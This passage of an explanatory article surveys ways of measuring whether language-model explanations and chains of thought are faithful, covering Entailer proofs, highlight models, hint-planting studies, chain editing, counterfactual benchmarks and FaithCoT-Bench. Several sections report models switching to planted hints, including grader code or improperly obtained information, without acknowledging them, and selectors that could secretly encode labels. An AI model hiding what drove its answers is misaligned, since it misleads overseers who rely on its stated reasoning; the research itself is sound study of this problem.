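If the premises scored 0.90 and 0.95 and the step scored 0.90, the proof would score about 0.77. Entailer can also try to prove a premise, and it keeps the longer proof if that raises the score. Here it supports the second premise with the facts that the buckle is made of metal and that metal is sometimes magnetic.

Entailer was no less accurate when it answered through proofs than when it judged each statement directly. It got 75.2% of a set of OpenBookQA questions right both ways. On QuaRTz, a second set of questions, it got 75.4% right with proofs and 74.1% without. A combined system chose whichever answer the model was more confident in, with or without a proof. For 16.8% of the OpenBookQA questions and 14.2% of the QuaRTz questions, it chose an answer other than the one with the best proof, so the proof no longer explained the choice.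 Combining the two methods did not significantly improve accuracy.

Tafjord and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that the answer follows from the reasoning. Entailer meets this definition by construction, but only for the final choice between proofs. The scores come from a neural network with 11 billion parameters, and the proof does not explain why the network gave a premise a score of 0.95. The network also receives the statement before it generates the premises, so it can generate support for a statement it already rates as likely.

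The failures suggest that this sometimes happens. The researchers examined 51 OpenBookQA questions that Entailer got wrong and the direct method got right. In about a fifth of them, one premise nearly repeated the statement it was meant to prove. The score of such a proof must depend mainly on the probability the model already assigns to the statement, so the proof adds very little to a direct answer.

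Designs based on highlights have related problems. In a select-predict model, a selector picks some words of the input, and a predictor assigns the label using only those words. Researchers often call the highlight faithful because the predictor had nothing else to use, but *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how it can still mislead.

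The selector might decide on the label itself and pass it to the predictor in a code. For example, it could mark words near the beginning of a review for "positive" and words near the end for "negative", whatever the words mean. To check whether the positions of the marked words carried information about the label, the researchers trained a separate classifier on those positions alone. For one select-predict model of film reviews, the classifier predicted the model's decision 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For another, it was right only 54% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents them from doing so.

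In another kind of failure, the highlight looks normal. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who praises a film about the history of Iran and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. The model wrongly labels the review negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. But its selector learned from human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. The selector therefore marks "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same label. A user would conclude that the model had put too much weight on "disappointed", although changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the decision.

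This case also counts against training on human explanations, because training on human highlights made the selector hide the real cause. A comparison with a gold highlight would probably give it credit for marking "disappointed", at least if the annotator had to justify the same negative label.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose having the predictor label the full text first. The selector then looks for words that support this label, and the predictor checks that those words alone produce the same label. The selector cannot influence the decision, and accuracy does not suffer. Ordinary select-predict models, which select words before predicting, are usually less accurate, with 13% to 22% more errors on one set of film reviews. However, the new order gives a weaker guarantee. The selected words are enough to produce the label, but they may not be the ones that led to it.

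Designs like these can support a claim of faithfulness, but each needs its own justification. Jacovi and Goldberg warn in their other paper that a model's inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has tested it. Human explanations contribute earlier, during training. Entailer learned to write proofs from the training portion of EntailmentBank, but its selection rule ties its answers to its proofs, and that link would hold equally well if every proof looked strange to people.

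### Whether plausibility and faithfulness rise together

Even if agreement with human explanations doesn't guarantee faithfulness, it would be useful if more plausible explanations were usually more faithful. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) report evidence of this correlation on e-SNLI and ComVE. They tested six versions of Google's Gemma-2: three sizes, each with and without additional training to follow instructions.

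They measured faithfulness with activation patching, a method for finding which of a model's internal states affect its output. It involves three runs:

1. The model processes the original input, and the researchers record its internal states.
2. They replace a few words so that the correct answer changes, and run the model again.
3. They repeat the second run, but insert one recorded state from the first run at a particular word and layer.

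If the inserted state makes the original output more likely again, it helped to produce that output. Repeating the third run for every word and layer gives a map of the states that influenced the output. The researchers made one map for the answer and another for the explanation, and used the cosine similarity of the two as the faithfulness score. A score of 1 means the maps show the same pattern of influence, and 0 means they are unrelated.

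On ComVE, the smallest model without instruction training scored −0.06 for faithfulness, and the largest instruction-trained model scored 0.51. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of each explanation on six questions, using the gold explanations as references. Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated on both datasets, more strongly on ComVE.

Yeo and colleagues urge caution because their sample was small, at 100 examples per task. The effective sample for the correlation seems even smaller, because it compares only six models. Larger and instruction-trained models tended to do better on both measures. They were also more accurate, so general ability could explain the whole correlation.

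A correlation between models also does not show that the more plausible of two explanations by the same model is the more faithful one. Even between models, a less plausible explanation can score higher for faithfulness. Yeo and colleagues give examples from CoS-E, which was not included in the correlation. The question is what kind of parents make the happiest child, and the answer is a loving couple. The smallest model wrote that couples who love each other and have a family often have very happy children, and scored 0.26. The largest wrote that birth, the act of sex and adoption are related to parents "but loving couple best describes parents", which is much less convincing but scored 0.70. Neither model had instruction training.

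The faithfulness score compares the internal states that produce the answer and the explanation, but it doesn't consider what the explanation states. A model could score well by using the same internal states to choose "contradiction" and to write that race tracks usually are in people's yards. The result also depends on the choice of measure. On CoS-E, the two larger instruction-trained models scored 0.39 and 0.37 with activation patching, but 0.89 and 0.15 with CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributed to the answer and the explanation.

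The plausibility ratings also partly concern faithfulness, because one of the six questions asked GPT-4o whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making. GPT-4o saw just the question, the choices, the answer and the explanations, so it could only judge whether the explanation sounded right.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system in which plausibility is useful but unrelated to faithfulness. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the more plausible highlights and would make better decisions because plausibility correlates with accuracy, even though no highlight reflects how the system reached its answer. Yeo and colleagues needed a separate measure of faithfulness for all six models to show that plausibility also correlates with faithfulness, and anyone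 who wants to rely on that correlation for a seventh model would need to measure its faithfulness too.

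## What data a test of faithfulness needs

A test of faithfulness needs data about the model under test, which a gold explanation does not provide. Researchers can control something that affects the model's answer, such as a word in the input or a rule taught in training, and check whether the explanation mentions it. They can also record the model's answers and measure how well its explanations help someone predict them.

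Explanation datasets can still supply the inputs for these tests. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) note in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the process behind a model's answer is usually unknown. Researchers therefore tend to change the input and draw conclusions from how the answer changes.

### Inserting words into existing inputs

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, apply this idea to e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE. Their test has three steps:

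1. Insert a word or short phrase that makes the model change its answer.
2. Have the model explain the new answer.
3. Count the explanation as unfaithful if it mentions none of the inserted words.

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. Changing "suit" to "blue suit" changed the prediction to "contradiction", which is sensible because the suit is black. But the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which ignores the colour.

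The test compares each model's explanation only with what made that model change its answer. The models learned to write explanations from gold ones, but the gold explanation for this pair doesn't affect the score.

The researchers trained a T5 model to suggest suitable words to insert, and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. They tested four explaining models, also versions of T5. The table shows the model with the most failures on each dataset.

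| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those with an explanation that left it out | Failures as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| CoS-E | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ComVE | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

The last column does not estimate how many of a model's explanations are unfaithful. The test covers only altered inputs, and trying more insertions would probably uncover more failures. An inserted word can also make a model focus on a different part of the sentence, which would be the real reason for the new answer. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but did not check.

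Some insertions also produce odd sentences, such as "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes." *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reuses the test with 20 insertions per input and has GPT choose the adjectives and adverbs to keep the text coherent.

The test is also easy to pass, because the explanation only has to mention the inserted word. If the model had written that tall men never wear blue suits, it would have passed, although that is probably not why it changed its answer.

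A second test by Atanasova and colleagues uses more of what the explanation states. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates, so a program can extract two statements from an explanation and give them to the model as a new premise and hypothesis. If the explanation was faithful, the label should stay the same. In one case, a model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When given the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", it answered "entailment".

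The templates that make e-SNLI explanations repetitive are therefore useful for this test, but they also limit it. The researchers could rebuild at most 45% of the e-SNLI test inputs this way, and none in CoS-E.

### Planting a hint

With large language models, researchers can add a cue for a particular answer to the prompt. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, the user remarks that a certain option is probably right. In another, the correct option in every worked example is "(A)". Accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by up to 36 percentage points when the cue favoured wrong answers, but the models' chains of thought hardly ever included it. The model in the museum ticket example, which copied £48 from the remark about the teacher, would fail this test.

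Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. These tests need no human explanations, only a set of multiple-choice questions and a record of each model's answers with and without the hint.

A model's answer can vary from one run to the next, so a change after a hint may be due to chance. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, measured how often this could happen. They gave mathematics problems to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, then repeated the ones each model got wrong, adding a hint from the user that suggested the right answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. When they ran those problems once more without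 the hint, 59% of the answers were right, so in many of these cases the model may not have needed it.

Researchers can reduce this problem by sampling several answers to each prompt or by using settings that make the output repeatable. Even with repeatable output, an irrelevant remark might have changed the answer too, so it would help to test such remarks for comparison.

### Deciding whether the model acknowledged the hint

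Once the answer has changed, someone or something still has to read the chain of thought and decide whether it acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much this decision matters. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 questions with five kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. They switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young classified all of these in three ways:

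- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- The same list, followed by a panel of three language models for chains that matched no pattern, found it in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found it in 69.7%.

The differences were much larger for some hints than for others.

| Where the hint comes from | Cases | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
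|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Code for grading the answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Improperly obtained information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The results for the pattern list alone are less reliable. The rates Young gives for each kind of hint average about 82%, which does not fit the overall figure of 74.4%.

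Many disagreements concern chains that mention the hint but do not present it as the reason for the answer. Typically, the chain mentions that the professor suggested B, then presents B as the result of the model's own analysis. The pattern list counts this as an acknowledgement, but Sonnet does not. Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet's reading seems closer to faithfulness, because the model chose B only when the prompt included the professor's remark, so it is doubtful that the model reached B independently.

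But Sonnet was not always stricter. It accepted a reference to the "expected format" of an answer as acknowledging a metadata hint. Nobody labelled the cases by hand, so it is unclear which classifier made fewer mistakes. *Lie to Me* (2026), the study that produced the data, likewise checked its classifier only against Sonnet.

The choice of classifier can also change which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models with the patterns and panel, but seventh with Sonnet. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%, both far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. They also used different prompts and a different model version, so the classifier may explain only part of that gap. Young recommends applying at least two classifiers and reporting the range.

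Results also depend on which text researchers examine. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought, then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so. A researcher who read only the answers would therefore find an acknowledgement in about a third of the cases, while one who also read the chains of thought would find one in 88%.

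Researchers also disagree about whether a chain that leaves out the hint is unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that such a chain can still be faithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to try a calculation that then determines its answer. A chain that omitted the hint would be incomplete, but it could still describe the calculation accurately. Atanasova and colleagues similarly concede that an explanation that omits the word they inserted may still report other reasons correctly.

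### Editing the chain of thought

Researchers can also change the chain of thought itself and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced several tests of this kind. In early answering, the model has to answer after seeing only part of its chain. Other tests insert a mistake into the chain or replace all of it with filler such as dots. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the chain to reach it.

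Suppose someone changes the child's ticket price in the museum example from £8 to £9. A model that adds up the prices in its chain should now answer £51, while the model that copied the teacher's £48 would probably still answer £48.

Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depended on the reasoning chain varied widely between tasks. Answers depended on it most for the algebra problems in AQuA and the logic questions in LogiQA, possibly because the model could not solve many of them without writing out the steps. The gain in accuracy from the chain was a poor predictor of how much the answer depended on it.

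The model still has access to the question, so *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a test that keeps the chain but replaces the question. If the answer changes, the model is taking it at least partly from the question rather than from the chain. When a step is missing from the chain, an unchanged answer does not prove that the chain was false, because a model that really solved the problem may be able to work out that step again.

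Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other. A faithful explanation should be self-consistent, but self-consistency does not show that the explanation describes the model's internal process.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined that process more directly by identifying internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought, then removing them. High overlap raised the chance that removal would have a large effect on the answer by only about 8% relative to the average. Some features that affected the answer matched nothing in the written chain. Overlap between internal states is therefore weak evidence about what caused the answer.

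### Counterfactual pairs written by people

Annotators can contribute to a faithfulness test by writing inputs instead of explanations. For *CEBaB* (2022), Eldar Abraham and colleagues had crowdworkers edit restaurant reviews to change only one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise). A worker might turn a complaint about the service into praise, or remove it. The edits expanded the 2,299 original reviews to about 15,000 texts, and other workers rated their sentiment.

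Each original review and its edited version form a counterfactual pair. A researcher can give both texts to any model and calculate the effect of the change:

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

Here f is the model's output, such as its probability for each star rating. Suppose a review praises the pasta but complains about the waiter, and an edited version praises both. One model might raise its average predicted rating from 3.1 to 4.6 stars, and another from 3.1 to 3.2. An explanation that the service strongly affected the predicted rating would be right for the first model and wrong for the second.

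CEBaB uses pairs that people write once, but it judges each model's explanations against that model's own outputs. It therefore avoids the problem in the race dog example, where two models that reasoned differently got the same score for the same sentence.

The method works only if the edit changes nothing else that matters. Someone who rewrites a complaint about a waiter may also make the review longer or more cheerful, which may also affect the model's output. CEBaB also covers only four aspects, which its designers chose in advance. It suits explanation methods that estimate how much a concept affected the output. To test a free-text explanation, someone would first have to turn it into such an estimate, and different readers might do this differently.

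*LIBERTy*, a benchmark from 2026, has a language model write the pairs. Its designers first specify how the concepts behind a text, such as a job applicant's CV, influence each other. They then change one concept, work out which others change with it, and have the language model write the new text. This costs less than human editing and defines more precisely what should differ within each pair. However, the designers chose the causal relations themselves, and a language model may not write the way real applicants do.

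### Models trained to follow a known rule

In all the tests so far, researchers have to infer what influenced the model. They know more if they teach the model a decision rule themselves. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on example choices between options such as two apartments. The choices followed randomly generated weights for attributes such as natural light and quiet surroundings, but the examples didn't show the weights. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

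The random weights are the important part of this design because a model trained on ordinary preferences could describe them correctly by guessing what most people want. If the random weights make the model strongly prefer dark apartments, a plausible guess would be wrong, so the model can give the right answer only if it has some access to what it learned.

The reported weights correlated with the ones the models used, though far from perfectly. Further training on accurate reports improved the correlation, including for kinds of choices that this training had not covered, which suggests that the models had not just memorised the correct reports.

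Researchers cannot assume that a model has learned exactly the rule they intended, so they have to use its choices to estimate how much weight it gives each attribute. This is fairly easy for a few numerical attributes but would be much harder for natural language inference. A rule added by fine-tuning may be easier or harder for the model to report than the habits it acquired in its original training. Good results in such an experiment therefore do not show that the same model is faithful when it explains an ordinary answer.

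### Predicting recorded answers

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Measuring it requires a record of the model's answers, right or wrong, but no knowledge of how the model reached them. However, an explanation can help the observer simply by giving away the answer. Anyone who reads "the two sentences conflict" can predict the label "contradiction" without learning anything about the model.

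Peter Hase and colleagues (2020) adjust for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They first check whether the observer can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. If so, the explanation counts as leaking. They then calculate the benefit separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two:

LAS = ½ × (A_leak − B_leak) + ½ × (A_non − B_non)

In each group, A is the share of the model's answers that the observer predicts correctly from the input and the explanation, and B is the share the observer predicts correctly from the input alone. The table uses invented results for 100 answers.

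| Explanations | Answers | Predicted from input alone | Predicted with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 9 | −0.05 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 89 | 0.31 |

Without the adjustment, the explanations appear to improve prediction by 31 percentage points. The adjusted score is only 0.175, because it gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight, however many there are of each, and the non-leaking ones do not help.

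Hase and colleagues applied the score to e-SNLI and CoS-E. They used a trained model as the observer and compared it with human observers in two experiments. Explanations from one of their models scored about the same as human-written ones.

That comparison also shows a limit of the method, whose formula doesn't require an explanation to describe the model's process. If a model is usually right, a good explanation of the correct label will often help an observer predict its answer. For instance, the model that reacts to "around" could write a sensible sentence about race tracks and yards every time it answers "contradiction". These sentences would make its answers easier to predict without revealing the role of "around". The recorded answers would reveal that role only if some were for inputs where "around" and the stated reason point to different labels.

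### Asking people whether reasoning is faithful

The most direct approach is probably to have people label chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for over 1,000 chains, which Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced when answering questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Unlike labels of step correctness, these labels are supposed to record whether the chain reflects the model's own reasoning, even if that reasoning contains errors.

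Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled the chains separately. They then discussed doubtful cases and disagreements, rechecked each other's labels, and discarded the cases they could not resolve. Their final agreement was between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These figures describe the labels after the discussion and removals, so they do not measure how often two people would independently reach the same verdict.

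The annotators had no access to the models' internal processes, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. Shen and colleagues divide these signs into two groups. About 42% of the unfaithful chains appeared to justify an answer chosen in advance, for example by discussing only the points in its favour. About 58% had a break in the reasoning, most often a missing step.

Neither sign reliably indicates what the model did. A chain with a missing step may be accurate if the model really skipped that step. But the chain that hides the teacher's £48 shows neither sign, so an annotator would presumably label it faithful.

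The label on one published example is hard to justify even from the text. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, the model traces the word to a Greek word for deep sleep, notes that its meaning has stayed the same, and correctly concludes that it did not stand for anything. The annotators labelled this chain unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, though no step appears to contradict another. In a second example, the recorded reason is worded as a guess: the model "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

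Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's actual reasoning, but they argue that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible traces, so signs in the text are a practical substitute. They plan to use methods that examine a model's internal calculations to check whether the signs match its decision process. They told annotators to disregard whether the answer was correct, and found many chains that were faithful but wrong.

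These labels differ from ordinary ratings of plausibility because the annotators judged whether a chain was a convincing account of the model's reasoning, rather than a convincing reason for the answer. They were still judging how convincing it was, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness applies.

### How far the labels follow correctness

The labels also depend partly on whether the answer was correct. Shen and colleagues report counts for each combination of correctness and faithfulness, but Angdembay and colleagues found different counts in the released data. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

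| | Counts in the paper | Counts in the released data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and faithful | 605 | 682 |
| Correct and unfaithful | 185 | 107 |
| Wrong and faithful | 189 | 281 |
| Wrong and unfaithful | 204 | 233 |
| Share of correct answers labelled unfaithful | 23% | 14% |
| Share of wrong answers labelled unfaithful | 52% | 45% |

Shen and colleagues state that nearly 40% of the chains fall outside the "correct and faithful" category. The share is 49% by their own counts (578 of 1,183), so correctness and faithfulness diverge more often than the paper claims.

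Annotators still labelled a chain unfaithful more often when its answer was wrong, more than twice as often in the paper's counts and more than three times as often in the released data. But correctness is far from determining the labels. In the paper's counts, a rule that calls a chain unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong would match only 68% of the labels, while calling every chain faithful would match 67%.

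Angdembay and colleagues found that the documentation for the released data had reversed the codes for correct and wrong answers. Anyone who relied on it would have confused unfaithful explanations of wrong answers with unfaithful explanations of correct ones. The maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026, after someone reported the error publicly.

The link with correctness matters when researchers use the benchmark to compare methods for detecting unfaithful chains. Angdembay and colleagues measured the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen unfaithful chain higher than a faithful one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scoring chains only by whether the answer was wrong gave 0.696 on the subset used for this comparison, and none of the methods based on calculated scores did better. GPT-4o-mini, judging chains without seeing the correct answer, reached 0.782 on the full set of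 labelled chains.

Its result was 0.830 among correct answers but 0.679 among wrong ones, and 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators could plausibly see whether an answer was right, so the high share of wrong answers among these chains may partly come from the annotation process.

Shen and colleagues also found that model judges usually did best. This is less surprising if the labels depend on visible signs, because a judge is given the same text as the annotators. The published judging prompt also describes the same two groups of signs. A good match shows that the judge can detect what the annotators recognised, but the benchmark cannot show whether either has identified how the model reached its answer.

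### When a behavioural test contradicts the labels

One of the benchmark's automatic scores comes from removing each of a chain's T steps in turn:

score = (1/T) × Σ |p(answer | full chain) − p(answer | chain without step i)|

A higher score means that the answer depends more on the written steps, so faithful chains should score higher. Angdembay and colleagues found that chains humans had labeled faithful tended to score lower. The probability that a faithful chain scored higher than an unfaithful one was only 0.349. Among correct answers, faithful chains averaged 0.230 and unfaithful ones 0.405.

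They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover a deleted step, while a model justifying an answer chosen in advance cannot. The score would then measure how strongly the answer depends on the text, and a low score would not mean that the chain is unfaithful. But the annotators' labels may also be wrong. Someone who defines a faithful chain as one that determines the answer could accept the score and reject those labels.

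To avoid relying on those verdicts, Angdembay and colleagues repeated the comparison with the hint cases described earlier. They counted a chain as unfaithful if the model had switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The score again pointed the wrong way, at 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This is weaker support than it seems, because the faithful chains all came from problems the model had solved without help, where we would expect it to recover missing steps most easily.

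The hint cases also give some support to the human labels. Angdembay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal states to recognise chains influenced by an unmentioned hint, then applied it to Llama's wrong answers in FaithCoT-Bench. It distinguished chains labelled unfaithful from those labelled faithful slightly better than chance, with an average result of 0.616. A classifier trained on the text of the same hint cases did no better than chance.

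So the labels may capture something about the model that is not obvious from the wording alone. But this result comes from 144 chains, and the same procedure failed for Qwen. The pattern reversed when the hints were in logic questions instead of mathematics problems, where the procedure worked for Qwen but not for Llama.
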